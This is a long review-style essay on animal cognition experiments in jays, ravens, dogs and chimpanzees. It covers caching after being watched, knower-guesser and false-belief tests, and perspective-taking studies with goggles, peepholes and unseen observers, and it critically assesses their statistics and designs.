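The 2001 data allow a rough check on the model's middle step, that jays fail more often at recovery if an onlooker has watched them cache. Emery and Clayton counted how many places a jay searched before it found its first worm. Among the jays that had watched and stolen, the averages in Davis were 2.2 after being watched and 3.2 after caching in private. In Cambridge they were 3.1 and 1.5, and with both trays together they were 4.2 and 4.6. None of these differences was significant, and two of the three were the opposite of what the model predicts.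 This is only modest evidence against the model, since a jay could find its first worm quickly and still search many empty sites later.

### A test with stolen peanuts

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the model in two experiments with the same eight jays. In the first, each jay had two 15-minute sessions to hide ten peanut halves, one session in view of its cage partner and one behind opaque dividers, with the same tray both times. The researchers marked the peanuts with dots, in an X for the watched session and a line for the private one, to tell them apart later. Later that day, the jay had ten minutes alone with the old tray and a new one.

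When the jays had been watched caching peanuts, they took a larger share of them out of the old tray than when they had cached in private (t(7) = 2.22, one-tailed p = 0.031). They also re-cached more of them (t(7) = 2.97, one-tailed p = 0.010). The journalist Michael Balter reported that the proportion re-cached was nearly twice as large after watched caching as after private caching.

Using a single tray makes this a sharp test because the model assigns the safety risk to the whole tray. A peanut hidden while another bird watched and one hidden in private next to it have the same value of *S* at any given moment, so the virtual bird has no reason to prefer one to the other. The real jays apparently did prefer one, which suggests that they remembered something about the social situation in which they had hidden each item.

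In the second experiment, Thom and Clayton looked at whether losing food makes jays cache more:

1. Each jay spent 15 minutes with a tray and an empty bowl, so it had nothing to hide. This was the "sham" session.
2. After a break, it could hide up to 20 peanuts in a different tray. It hid 13.7 on average, and the experimenters then removed them all out of its sight.
3. It later had ten minutes with 40 new peanuts, a new tray, and either the robbed tray or the sham tray. Each jay had one trial with each.

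If the model were right, the stress of finding the robbed tray empty should have made the jays cache more. They cached about the same amount whichever tray they got back (t(7) = -0.36, p = 0.730). They put a smaller share of their peanuts in the robbed tray than in the sham one (t(7) = 3.8, p = 0.007), so they had noticed the theft.

Clayton and colleagues describe another experiment on cache loss, in which researchers repeatedly stole the jays' worms but left their peanuts. Over several trials the jays almost stopped hiding worms and hid more peanuts instead. Losing food seems to make jays change what they hide and where, and neither experiment shows any sign of a general urge to cache.

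### How much the test refutes

These results count against the model's claims that caching and re-caching come from a single drive and that unexpected loss increases that drive. Thom and Clayton conclude more broadly that the stress model can't explain re-caching in scrub-jays. They are probably right about the published version of the model, but their evidence has some weak points.

- They used one-tailed tests in the first experiment, on the grounds that they were repeating earlier findings. With two-tailed tests, the result for peanuts taken from the tray would have had a p-value of about 0.06. The result for peanuts re-cached would still have been significant, at about 0.02.
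- The watched peanuts always had the X and the private ones always had the line. A jay that preferred one mark, or used the marks to tell the peanuts apart, could have produced the same result. Swapping the marks for half the birds would have ruled this out.
- They counted the peanuts left over after each caching session but not how often the jays moved peanuts during it. They found no sign that jays cached more peanuts in company. As they acknowledge, the jays may still have moved the same peanuts more often, which is the step on which the model depends.
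- The second experiment measured how many new peanuts the jays hid, and not whether they re-cached old ones. The model treats these as the same thing, so the test is fair to the model as published. A revised model in which stress affects only re-caching would survive it.
- With eight birds, the second experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Thom and Clayton argue that the effect should have been large, since the jays lost everything they had hidden, whereas the model needs only a few failed searches.

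In Balter's report, Van der Vaart accepted that Thom and Clayton had "definitely shown" that re-caching is not as simple as her model makes it, but suggested that the sham session might have stressed the jays as much as the theft did. This objection is weakened by the fact that every jay went through both the sham session and the theft before each test, and only the tray that came back was different. Any stress left over from having nothing to hide was therefore present both times. The objection holds only if seeing the sham tray revived that frustration about as strongly as seeing the robbed tray caused stress.

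Amanda Seed, who studies animal cognition at St Andrews, told Balter that the results could bring the model down "like a pack of cards". She offered two other explanations for the lack of extra caching. The jays might have noticed the theft too late for it to affect how much they cached, or they might have spent their time looking for the missing peanuts instead of hiding new ones. The first seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since the jays noticed in time to hide their new peanuts away from the robbed tray. The second is harder to dismiss, because the session lasted only ten minutes and the jays did search the empty compartments.

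Neither of Thom and Clayton's experiments is evidence against Penn and Povinelli's learned rule. A jay that had learned to move whatever it hid in front of another bird would also pick out the watched peanuts. If watched and unwatched peanuts were in the same tray, though, the jay would have to remember whether another jay had been there when it hid each one, even if it needed no idea of what the other jay saw.

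## Telling who saw the food being hidden

Scrub-jays seem to remember which bird watched them hide food in a tray. To make full use of this memory, an animal has to connect what another animal saw earlier with what that animal will do now. Huber and Lonardo call this knowledge attribution. It is harder than working out what another animal can see at the moment, because the other animal's current posture doesn't show what it saw before.

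Povinelli and two colleagues introduced the usual test, the knower-guesser test, in work with chimpanzees published in 1990. It normally goes like this:

1. Somebody hides food in one of several containers behind a screen, so that the subject knows there is food but not where it is.
2. One person, the knower, can see the hiding. Another, the guesser, cannot, because she has left the room, turned away or covered her eyes.
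3. The screen comes down and the two people point to different containers.
4. The subject chooses a container.

An animal that connects seeing with knowing should follow the person who saw the food being hidden (the knower) over the one who didn't (the guesser). Zeiträg and colleagues list chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, dogs, horses and pigs among the mammals that have passed some version of this test. But the animal can usually see how the experimenter keeps the guesser from learning where the food is. If the guesser leaves the room, for example, a dog that trusts whoever stayed will choose correctly without any concept of knowledge.

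### Ravens and rivals that saw the cache

Ravens rarely have reason to trust another's advice about food, so the raven experiments use competition instead of pointing. In *Ravens, Corvus corax, differentiate between knowledgeable and ignorant competitors*, Bugnyar and Heinrich (2005) tested both birds that had stored food and birds that wanted to pilfer it. The researchers controlled which birds could see the caching, so some competitors knew where the food was and others did not. When storers and pilferers later went to get the food, both treated knowledgeable competitors differently from ignorant ones.

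A raven that has stored food could also simply be responding to how a competitor behaves. Uninformed ravens typically search in short bouts in many places, and informed ones may behave differently. Bugnyar and Heinrich concluded that this did not fully explain the storers' tactics, because the tactics also depended on whether the competitor had earlier been able to see the food being hidden.

A competitor's behaviour may be a poor guide to what it knows. Bugnyar and Heinrich, in *Pilfering ravens (Corvus corax) adjust their behaviour to social context and identity of competitors*, report that potential pilferers rarely approach a cache until the storer has left the area. If the experimenters stop the storer from leaving, pilferers first search places where there is no cache, much as a bird that had not seen the food being hidden would. They may be hiding what they know, or just keeping clear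 of a storer that would attack them. Either way, a storer that remembers who was watching has an advantage over one that relies on its rivals' current behaviour.

But if whatever blocked the competitor's view also hid the competitor from the storer, as the towel did in the scrub-jay experiment, the storer might remember only which birds it had seen. Zeiträg and colleagues report only one knower-guesser test in birds, and it addresses this problem. A raven watched a person hide food while two other ravens were nearby, one with a clear view and one with an obstructed view. The first raven then entered the arena with one of the other two. It had seen where the food was hidden, so it only had to judge whether its rival would race it to the food.

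The ravens' behaviour matched what their rivals had been able to see, including when a rival had been visible at only one of two hiding events. The experiment also varied the rival's view independently of the subject's, and the ravens took account of whether the rival's view was blocked. They must therefore have remembered more than which birds were present at each cache. The stress-and-memory model of re-caching can't explain this result either, because a person hid the food and the raven had no caching memories that could be mistaken.

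An animal that only reads behaviour could still use a rival's line of gaze. It might remember that nothing stood between the rival's head and the food, and expect the rival to go for it. Bugnyar and colleagues accept that line of gaze is a confound in the earlier experiments on chimpanzees, monkeys and corvids, so they tested ravens with a competitor that the birds could hear but not see.

### Dogs choosing between two informants

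Dogs failed an early test of knowledge attribution, the second fetching experiment by Kaminski's team. A person watched one toy go behind a barrier, then left the room. While she was away, the dog saw a second toy go behind another barrier. When she came back and asked the dog to fetch, it was no more likely to bring one toy than the other. Huber points out that bringing either toy obeys the command, so the dogs had little reason to consider which one she knew about.

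Knower-guesser tests give dogs a better reason to pay attention to who saw the food being hidden, because they get food only if they pick the right informant. Maginnity and Grace published the first clearly positive results in 2014. While the food was being hidden, one informant could see it and the other could not. The dogs preferred a person who had stayed in the room to one who had left, a person who had covered her cheeks to one who had covered her eyes, and a person who had watched to one who had looked at the ceiling. Two further experiments ruled out smell and accidental signals from the owners or informants as explanations.

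In all of these tests the guesser visibly behaved differently from the knower, so the dogs may simply have learned that people who stare at the ceiling seldom lead them to food. Catala and colleagues repeated the main test with 16 new pet dogs and added one in which the two informants behaved alike. A third person knelt between them and hid the food behind a screen. Both informants looked down and to the same side, so that one faced the person hiding the food and the other faced away. Each test had 24 trials.

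| Test | Difference between the informants | Trials in which dogs followed the knower | Dogs that followed the knower on the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both informed | The "knower" hid the food while the "guesser" watched | 56% | 10 of 16 |
| Guesser absent | The guesser left the room during the hiding | 72% | 11 of 15 |
| Same gaze direction | Only the knower had the hiding in view | 62% | 13 of 16 |

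The first two results closely match those of Maginnity and Grace, whose dogs followed the knower in 58% and 73% of trials. The dogs did not improve during any of the tests, and most of them followed the knower on the first trial in which both informants looked in the same direction, so they had not learned to do this during the experiment. The knower is unlikely to have pointed more confidently, because the informants swapped roles repeatedly and both always knew where the food was.

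The result with the same gaze direction is modest, since 62 per cent is only about three more correct choices than chance in 24 trials. Three dogs individually did better than chance, but two of them chose the knower in 17 of 24 trials, which is significant only with a one-tailed test.

The screen hid the containers but not the people, so the dogs could still see that one informant was turned towards the person hiding the food and the other was turned away. A dog could pass by trusting whoever was turned towards that person. Catala and colleagues themselves think the simplest explanation is that dogs generalise from everyday life, where they can learn what follows when people look towards or away from things.

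They also report that the knower looked straight to the side and did not follow the hand movements. Huber, who worked on the experiment, now says that the knower may sometimes have followed the hiding with her head and eyes. He and his colleagues in Vienna therefore repeated the test with more dogs and had both informants stare at the wall. This time the dogs did not reliably prefer the knower, but they did prefer her when the guesser turned her back. Huber adds that individual dogs performed inconsistently when the team retested them over a year.

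The repeat was still under review when Huber described it in March 2026, but it should probably count for more than the original because it was larger and better controlled. Together the two experiments suggest that dogs prefer an informant who visibly pays attention, but they are not good evidence that dogs work out what a person knows from where she was standing.

### Competing with a person for hidden food

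Pointing tests might miss an ability that dogs use mainly when they compete. In *Do dogs know what humans know?*, Noordenbos, Beerda and colleagues (2025) adapted a competitive test that chimpanzees had passed. A dog and an unfamiliar woman sat on opposite sides of a board with three cups on it. The dog watched an experimenter put food under two of the cups and saw that the third was empty. A curtain blocked the woman's view for part of this, so she saw food go under only one cup.

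The dog and the woman then took turns choosing a cup. When the woman chose first, a curtain hid her choice from the dog. A dog that understood what she knew would expect her to have emptied the cup they had both seen filled, so it should have chosen the other. When the dog chose first, both cups still held food, so it had no reason to prefer either.

Twenty-two dogs took the test, with these average choices:

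| Who chose first | Cup that only the dog saw filled | Cup that both saw filled | Empty cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| The dog | 38% | 33% | 24% |

The second row adds up to only 95%, apparently because one dog missed a day and was counted as zero. Without that dog, the figures would be about 40%, 35% and 25%.

When the woman chose first, the dogs chose the cup that only they had seen filled more often than the one-third expected by chance (p = 0.006). But dogs that avoided the empty cup and had no preference between the other two would also choose each of those more than a third of the time. The dogs chose a filled cup in 81% of these trials, so an even split would have been about 41% each, close to the 44% and 37% observed. The difference between the two filled cups was not significant (p = 0.32), and neither was the effect of who chose first (p = 0.25). Chimpanzees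 given the original version did change their choices according to who went first.

One of the control conditions makes even the slight preference hard to interpret. In it, the woman saw none of the food being hidden and then chose first, out of the dog's sight, so the dog could not infer which cup she took. The dogs still chose the filled cup that she had left in 52% of trials and the one she had taken in 26%. When they had watched her choose, the figures were similar, at 50% and 30%. The direct comparison in the control condition was not significant, but Noordenbos and colleagues suspect that some dogs picked up accidental cues. The curtain was not soundproof, so the dogs may have heard which cup the experimenter lifted, or they may have noticed the woman glance at it afterwards.

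Even a clear success would not have ruled out behaviour reading. The dogs could see whether the woman's curtain was open as the food went under each cup, and they could have used this to predict which cup she would take. They had little chance to learn such a rule, though, because the curtains always stayed open during training.

The negative result leaves open whether dogs can attribute knowledge, because the task was hard for them in other ways. Only 24 of 42 dogs passed the training. Dogs are drawn to things that people handle, which may be why, in 30% of trials, they chose the cup they had just seen the woman empty. They also tend to defer to people, so some may not have treated her as a rival. Noordenbos and colleagues suggest testing two dogs against each other.

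Dogs do best when the informed person stays in the room with the target in view, and worse when she leaves or a curtain blocks her view. Dogs may find it hard to recall what a person saw before such an interruption. But we would also expect this pattern if they trust whoever paid attention throughout.

### Advice from someone with a false belief

So far, the ignorant person has only lacked information. In 2021, Lucrezia Lonardo and colleagues in Vienna tested whether dogs distinguish a person with a false belief from one with a true belief. Each dog watched food go into one of two opaque buckets and then saw it moved to the other. A human informant then recommended the first bucket, which was now empty. For some dogs, the informant had been out of the room when the food was moved, so she should have believed her own advice. For the others, she had been in the room for the move and had left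 either before or after it.

According to Huber, 61.5% of the 260 dogs in the experiment ignored the advice and went straight to the food. The informant with the false belief misled 48% of dogs, compared with 29% for the informant with the true belief.

Huber notes that human infants and great apes did the opposite in similar tests, so the researchers had to explain both why the dogs responded differently to the two informants and why the difference went the way it did. Their first explanation was that the dogs were willing to go along with an informant who had missed the move because she had made an honest mistake. An informant who had seen the food move and still recommended the empty bucket must have been deceiving the dog or had some other motive.

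For this explanation to be right, dogs would have to track the informant's belief, compare it with her advice, judge her honesty, and then follow advice they knew was wrong because she meant well. Huber acknowledges that the researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the results.

Another possibility is an altercentric bias, in which an animal's behaviour shifts towards what another individual believes. For example, children who know what is in a box search it for longer if an experimenter believes it contains a reward. A dog with this bias would be drawn to the empty bucket when the informant believed the food was there, without having to judge her motives.

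Dogs that only read behaviour could also have produced this result, because the two groups saw the informant leave at different times. The informant with the false belief had been present only while the food was in the first bucket, so her return might have reminded the dog of that bucket. The other informant had also been present when the food went into the second bucket. This association would explain the direction of the effect without dogs representing beliefs, although nobody has shown that dogs form it.

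Unlike the other breeds, the 50 terriers followed the informant with the true belief more often than the one with the false belief, as infants and apes did. None of these explanations accounts for that result. Huber suggests that terriers may differ because people bred them to hunt on their own. The difference could also be due to chance, since the subgroup was fairly small.

### What the informant could hear

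To remove the difference in the informant's behaviour, Lonardo, Berndl and colleagues (2025) based the test on what she could hear rather than see in *Is dogs’ tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues influenced by humans’ auditory perspective?* The informant crouched facing the wall, with her back to the buckets. Each bucket had a lid with ten bells on it, so she could follow the food by ear. In practice trials she always recommended the right bucket from this position, so the dogs had a chance to learn that she could.

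In the test, all the dogs saw the food go into the first bucket, with the bells ringing, and then into the second. The move was noisy for one group, but for the other two the experimenter kept it quiet by taking off her shoes, lifting the first lid carefully, and using a second bucket with padding inside and bells that had no clappers. The informant then recommended the first bucket, as in the 2021 experiment. Eighty dogs took part in each condition, and each dog had one test trial.

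| Condition | What the informant did during the move | Sound of the move | Dogs that followed her to the empty bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Faced the wall | Silent | 50% |
| True belief | Faced the wall | Noisy | 39% |
| Sound control | Watched | Silent | 38% |

If the dogs responded only to the sounds they heard, the two silent conditions should have given similar results. If they responded only to whether the informant was watching, the first two conditions should have given similar results. If they were sensitive to the informant's belief, they should have followed her more often in the first condition than in either of the others. The percentages fit this last prediction, but the differences amounted to nine or ten dogs out of 80 and were not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

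Lonardo and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect as large as the 19 percentage points found in 2021. They estimate that they would have needed 420 dogs for an 85% chance of detecting the effect they observed. When they combined their data with data from 180 dogs in the earlier experiment, dogs followed the informant with the false belief more often than the one with the true belief (p = 0.044). The earlier data already contained this effect, so the combined result is not independent support for it.

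Lonardo and colleagues' Bayesian analysis gave mixed results. It gave an 88% probability that dogs follow the informant most often when she has a false belief. But a model that assumed no difference between conditions predicted the data better, with a log Bayes factor of 1.73. They call this extremely weak evidence. If they used natural logarithms, though, the data were about 5.6 times as likely under that model, which researchers usually count as moderate evidence.

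The dogs may also have assumed that somebody facing a wall was not listening. If so, the true-belief informant would have seemed as ignorant as the other one, and the dogs should have followed both equally often. Instead, they treated her almost exactly like the informant who had watched, although the differences are so small that this could be luck.

The design doesn't completely rule out behaviour reading. A dog could distrust anyone who watched the move, or was in the room while the second bucket rang, and then recommended the first bucket. That rule uses only what the dog can see and hear, and predicts the same pattern as attributing belief. But it is more complicated than a rule about people who leave the room, and these dogs would have had few chances to learn it. A clear difference between the conditions would therefore have been better evidence for belief attribution than the 2021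 result. Lonardo and colleagues suspect the difference was smaller because at least some dogs rely mainly on people's visible behaviour, which in this experiment was the same whether the informant's belief was true or false.

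## Inferring an observer who is out of sight

In most of the experiments so far, the animal could see the observer at some point, so it could have followed a rule about heads, eyes and lines of sight. To rule this out, researchers have given animals first-hand experience of an unfamiliar barrier and tested whether they use that experience to work out what somebody else can see. In some of these experiments the observer is also out of sight, and only a sound suggests that anyone is there.

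### Heyes's goggles

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed a test for chimpanzees that uses two pairs of goggles. From the outside they differ only in the colour of their rims, say red and blue, but the wearer can see through only one pair. The test would go like this:

1. The chimpanzee holds each pair over its own eyes and discovers which one it can see through. For half of the chimpanzees this is the red pair, and for the others the blue pair. They never see anyone else wearing goggles.
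2. The chimpanzee learns a knower-guesser task, in which it gets food by following the trainer who stayed in the room during the hiding and not the one who left.
3. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay, one wearing red goggles and the other blue. The experimenters reward the chimpanzee on all of these trials or on none, so it can't learn from them which trainer to follow.

A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the trainer in the see-through goggles. In earlier tests, it could have learned how people behave when they turn away or cover their eyes. But it has never seen how a person in red goggles behaves, so it can't have learned a rule about that. It can judge what the trainer sees only from what the red pair did to its own view. The random colours also deal with Heyes's objection to Whiten's test, that a new cue might work because it looks like a familiar one.

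Heyes also suggested a version that measures how quickly chimpanzees learn. A single trainer wears one pair of goggles or the other while the food is hidden, and then points. For half of the chimpanzees, the trainer points to the food when wearing the see-through pair and to the empty place when wearing the opaque pair. For the other half, this is reversed. The colour rule is equally complicated for both groups, so if the first group learns faster, the chimpanzees probably expected people in see-through goggles to know more.

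### Objections to the goggles test

The philosopher Robert Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner objected that an animal could pass the test by thinking about the barrier rather than about seeing. It might learn that red goggles are transparent, just as it might learn that they are heavy, and combine this with a rule that people respond to an object when nothing opaque lies between the object and their eyes.

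*Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* raises a similar objection and describes a way around it for human adults. It uses two telescopes instead of goggles, one of which makes an object at a particular distance invisible. Both have transparent lenses, so a person can't work out which one hides the object from a rule about opaque barriers.

Heyes accepts that an animal could in principle pass by using a concept of transparency, but notes that nobody has shown that animals have one. Even an animal that passed this way would seem to be applying its own experience of seeing to others, because it would have learned that a barrier is transparent by looking through it, and then expected this to affect what another individual does. Passing would therefore not prove that an animal has a full concept of seeing, but it would rule out the simpler rules that could explain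 earlier results.

Failing the test would show less than passing it. Whiten (1998), in *Triangulation, intervening variables, and experience projection*, called the test excellent for experience projection but noted that this is only one kind of mindreading. An animal that fails might still understand what others see without inferring this from its own experience.

### Infants and apes

Human infants pass a version of the test at 18 months. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks let some infants try an ordinary blindfold and others a trick one that they could see through. Infants who had tried the trick blindfold were more likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult.

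The results for apes are mixed. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) gave 25 chimpanzees experience with opaque and see-through face masks. The chimpanzees followed a masked person's gaze in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had tried. In a second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from a box with an opaque lid or one with a mesh lid. Both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzees when closed, but the person could see through the mesh. The chimpanzees had been able to see through it themselves when the lid was open. They chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, slightly more often than chance (p = 0.036).

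The researchers also tested the chimpanzees with nobody there, but only with an opaque and a transparent lid, so they don't know whether the chimpanzees disliked the mesh for some other reason. A later eye-tracking experiment by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues was also positive. Apes that had found a barrier opaque were more likely to expect a person behind it to act on a false belief than apes that had been able to see through it. Povinelli co-wrote a critique of that experiment.

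### Ravens and the peephole

Bugnyar and colleagues applied the idea to caching. They used two neighbouring rooms with two windows in the wall between them. Each window had a wooden cover with a two-centimetre peephole that the researchers could open or close separately. Ten hand-raised ravens started the experiment, and none had taken part in a caching experiment before.

The ravens first learned what a peephole was for. A person in the next room called each raven's name and showed it a piece of cheese through the hole. When the raven looked through, the person buried the cheese and let the raven in to find it. To pass, a raven had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. Nine ravens passed, but the tenth seemed scared of the peepholes and took no further part. The researchers closed the hole after each session so the ravens could not look through it from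 the other side.

In the tests, each raven had four minutes to hide pieces of cheese and dog food in one of the rooms. There were three conditions:

| Condition | Windows | Peepholes | Competitor in the next room | Trials per raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Open | Closed | Live, and visible to the cacher | 4 |
| Non-observed | Covered | Closed | Live, but only audible | 4 |
| Peephole | Covered | One open | None, only recorded sounds | 2 |

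In the peephole trials, a hidden loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven of the same sex as the cacher that was neither its sibling nor a close companion. The cacher heard a call just before it got its food, wingbeats about 30 seconds later and another call in the second minute. After every trial, the researchers let other ravens in to search for the caches, so the cacher had good reason to protect its food.

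When other ravens can see them, ravens finish their caches faster and return less often to improve them. Bugnyar and colleagues predicted that they would do the same when a peephole was open. The table gives the p-values after a correction that multiplies each by three, because there were three conditions to compare:

| Comparison | Time taken to finish a cache | Returns to improve a cache |
|---|---|---|
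| Peephole and non-observed | p = 0.012 | p = 0.024 |
| Peephole and observed | p = 0.08 | p = 0.94 |

The ravens finished faster and made fewer improvements in the peephole trials than in the non-observed ones. The p-value for speed shows that all nine birds finished faster when the peephole was open. Nine birds allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of faster and slower, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/512, or 0.012 after the correction, and the experiment reached this minimum.

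### Did the ravens act as if they were being watched?

Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the ravens treated the peephole condition like the observed one, because neither measure differed significantly between the two. This conclusion is not justified for caching time. The comparison gave Z = -2.192, a p-value of about 0.03 before correction and 0.08 after it. Such a correction is a sensible precaution when researchers claim to have found a difference, but it makes a claim of no difference easier to support.

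With nine birds, this value of Z also means that seven or eight of them differed in the same direction, so caching times in the two conditions were probably different. To show that the times were equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide how small a difference would be unimportant and then show that the real difference was smaller. There is no sign of a difference in the number of returns, but nine birds are too few to rule out a modest one.

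The ravens were more careful when the peephole was open than when they could hear a competitor but every opening was closed. For the main question, this result matters more than the difference between their responses to the peephole and the window. A raven that understood seeing could reasonably treat a small hole with an unseen bird behind it as a different threat from a large window with a visible one.

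That comparison has weaknesses too, because the peephole trials differed from the non-observed trials in two ways. A peephole was open and a loudspeaker played in the next room, and the experiment did not test either change alone. The open peephole alone might have affected the ravens, since during training it had meant that a person was about to hide cheese next door. A raven hoping for more cheese might rush its caching and then neglect its caches.

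Bugnyar and colleagues argue that neither the hole nor the recordings alone can explain the results. The ravens had never cached near an open peephole, so they had not learned how to behave there. If the recordings had sounded strange, the ravens should have become more cautious in general. Instead, they went back to look at their caches about equally often in all three conditions, and only returns to touch and improve a cache became rarer. A watched raven should behave this way because other ravens are drawn to places they see a bird touch but make little use of its gaze to find food. This pattern counts against fear or distraction as explanations, though trials with the missing controls would be more convincing.

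The choice of measures may also have exaggerated the effects. The researchers used only measures that had differed between the observed and non-observed conditions in the first few trials, then included those trials in the averages they compared with the peephole trials. If the ravens happened to cache unusually slowly in the early non-observed trials, the peephole's effect would seem larger than it was. But this bias is unlikely to explain why all nine ravens changed in the same direction.

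The stress-and-memory model of re-caching doesn't fit the results, since it predicts that ravens return to their caches more often when stressed. The ravens had spent their lives around people who controlled their food, which may have helped them learn about peepholes, but this is a limited objection. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that human children also depend on adults for food and learn from them, and nobody takes this to show that children don't understand seeing.

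### The part of the room that the hole did not show

An open peephole showed only part of the caching room, so a raven that could work out what a competitor would see through it would be expected to hide its food in the rest of the room. The researchers photographed the room through each hole to find out which caches were visible.

The ravens made an average of 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 in view. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant (p = 0.297), although a few individuals seemed to choose the side away from the open hole. We can't tell how much of the difference to expect by chance without knowing how large and how attractive each part of the room was.

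Bugnyar and colleagues suggest that ravens may need to see a competitor to use barriers well. They also note that nobody knows when children can solve this problem or how reliably adults would. This caveat seems fair, since a raven would have to picture the room from a position where it had never stood while the hole was open. But because the ravens failed, the experiment is evidence only that they were more careful when the hole was open, not that they understood what could be seen through it.

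Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind might be enough to explain this. A raven would represent the possibility that a competitor "encounters" its cache, without representing what the competitor experiences. Bugnyar and colleagues point out that the theory would need some extension, because the raven would have to use its own experience at the hole to consider that a bird it couldn't see might encounter the cache.

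Povinelli and three colleagues published a critique of the experiment in 2020. Lonardo and colleagues cite it for the view that ravens may reason about objects, other animals, barriers and their arrangement, but not about mental states. This would be the kind of abstract behaviour reading that Heyes thinks possible. An experiment with a visible hole is poorly suited to rule it out, because an open peephole looks like an opening, and the ravens already knew about openings from the windows. In the goggles test, by contrast, an animal can infer nothing from the rim colour until it has looked through the goggles.

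### Dogs and a person they cannot see

Bräuer and colleagues put forbidden food in a tunnel, where dogs had to use a paw to get it out. While reaching for the food, the dogs couldn't see the person who had forbidden it, but she could still see or hear them. The dogs avoided making noise but did not try to keep out of her sight.

According to Scientific American's *Who's Better at Sneaking Around*, the researchers thought dogs probably judge what a person can see and hear by what the dogs themselves see and hear. This egocentric strategy would explain both results. A dog hears the noise it makes, so its own hearing is a good guide to what a person nearby can hear. But the person here could see the dog when the dog couldn't see her, so the dog couldn't use its own sight to judge what she saw.

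Lonardo and colleagues later gave dogs two versions of the goggles test, using a blue tunnel and a yellow tunnel. One tunnel had a transparent screen inside and the other had an opaque one. Each dog first stood on the side of the room where the experimenter would later be and watched someone show food or a ball at both tunnels, so it could find out which one it could see through. From its starting point in each test, the dog could see the tunnels but not the screens inside them.

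In the first experiment, the researchers checked that the dogs remembered which tunnel was which. The experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping sounds. Of the 32 dogs in the final sample, 23 went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen, where they could see what she was doing (p = 0.020). The researchers excluded five other dogs that never looked through the screen.

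The experimenter then knelt in full view and looked towards one of two buckets on the dog's side of the room. She could see one bucket through the transparent screen, but the opaque screen hid the other. The dogs tended to look first in the direction she looked (60% of first looks). Which screen was in the way did not significantly affect where they looked first (p = 0.715) or which bucket they visited first (p = 0.073).

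The dogs also spent a similar share of their time looking towards the bucket, whichever screen was in the way. The researchers tested whether the two conditions were equivalent, which Bugnyar's team did not do with the ravens. They ruled out a difference of more than 25 percentage points in either direction (p = 0.02), but that margin is wide, and they could have missed a smaller effect that still mattered. A Bayes factor of 0.21 gives some further support, as the data were nearly five times as likely if the screen made no difference.

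Chimpanzees failed a similar gaze-following test, so this task may be a poor measure of what an animal knows about seeing. The experimenter had also put both buckets in place herself, so a dog that remembered this might think she was drawing its attention to a bucket she could not see.

### Stealing from behind the tunnels

The second experiment gave dogs more reason to care about what the experimenter could see. She forbade each of 60 dogs to take either of two treats, one in front of each tunnel. In some trials she then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels, where she could see only the treat beyond the transparent screen, and in others she left the room. The researchers chose breeds that had done well in the earlier experiment with transparent and opaque barriers, and left out extremely obedient or disobedient dogs.

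If the dogs had used their experience of the tunnels, they should have stolen the treat beyond the opaque screen first when the experimenter was hiding. They showed no preference for either treat, and it made no difference whether she was hiding or had left (p = 0.773). They did wait longer before stealing when she was still in the room (p < 0.001), so they hadn't forgotten her. But they waited just as long whichever treat they took.

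The dogs may have had little reason to choose carefully, since the experimenter didn't intervene when they stole in front of the transparent screen and they could usually eat both treats. The curtain might also have made her seem less able to stop them. Bugnyar's ravens faced a more realistic threat, because other birds came in and looked for their caches after each trial. But the dogs showed no preference even on their first trial, before they could have learned that the experimenter would do nothing.

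Lonardo and colleagues conclude that the experiments give no evidence of experience projection in dogs, but leave open whether a better task would reveal it. They suggest repeating the experiments with the screens in plain view. If dogs still ignored the screens, the task or their motivation would explain their failure better than a lack of experience projection.

### The sound of chopping carrots

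In *Canine perspective taking: Anticipating the behavior of an unseen human*, Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025) modelled an experiment with dogs on the raven study. A curtain and a fence separated the dogs' part of the room from a small "kitchen". A gap with a window in the middle let a dog see into the kitchen from only one of two feeding places.

1. The dog explored the room while an experimenter sat in the kitchen chopping carrots. It found dry food on a plate at each place in turn. At one place, it could see her through the window while it ate.
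2. The experimenter put sausage on two plates and forbade the dog to take it. To stay in the experiment, a dog had to leave the sausage alone while she was in the room but steal it when she had gone.
3. In the test, there was sausage at both places and nobody in the kitchen. A loudspeaker near the kitchen table played the sound of chopping to some dogs and street noise to the others. Each dog had only one trial.

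Of the 36 dogs that heard chopping, 28 (78%) went first to the plate from which they had been unable to see the experimenter, compared with 20 of the 37 dogs (54%) that heard street noise. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 45 percentage points, so the effect could be large or very small.

The sound could have attracted the dogs instead of warning them. They preferred the plate nearer to the chopping, and some may have learned at home that chopping leads to food. Huber and colleagues think this unlikely, because most dogs eat commercial food, and a dog attracted by the sound should have gone to the window where it could look for the source. They acknowledge that an unfamiliar sound would have been a better test.

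The dogs that heard chopping approached a plate about as quickly as the dogs that heard street noise (p = 0.890). If the chopping had made them think that the experimenter was there, we might expect them to hesitate, since the dogs in the tunnel experiment waited longer when the experimenter was in the room. Perhaps they saw no need to wait because the unseen plate felt safe, but then the few dogs that chose the other plate should have been slower, and there was no sign that they were.

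### An egocentric strategy that uses memory

The dogs in the carrot experiment couldn't have been following the simplest egocentric strategy, because nobody was visible during the test. But a dog could have followed an egocentric strategy from memory. It had seen the experimenter from one feeding place but not the other, so when it heard her again, it could have avoided the first place without thinking about what she could see.

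The experiment doesn't distinguish this egocentric explanation from perspective taking, because the dog could see the experimenter from the same place where she could see the dog. Huber and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that even the egocentric explanation requires the dog to remember a single brief experience and connect it with a sound, so the result still shows that dogs can anticipate a person's behaviour without any visible cue from that person at the time.

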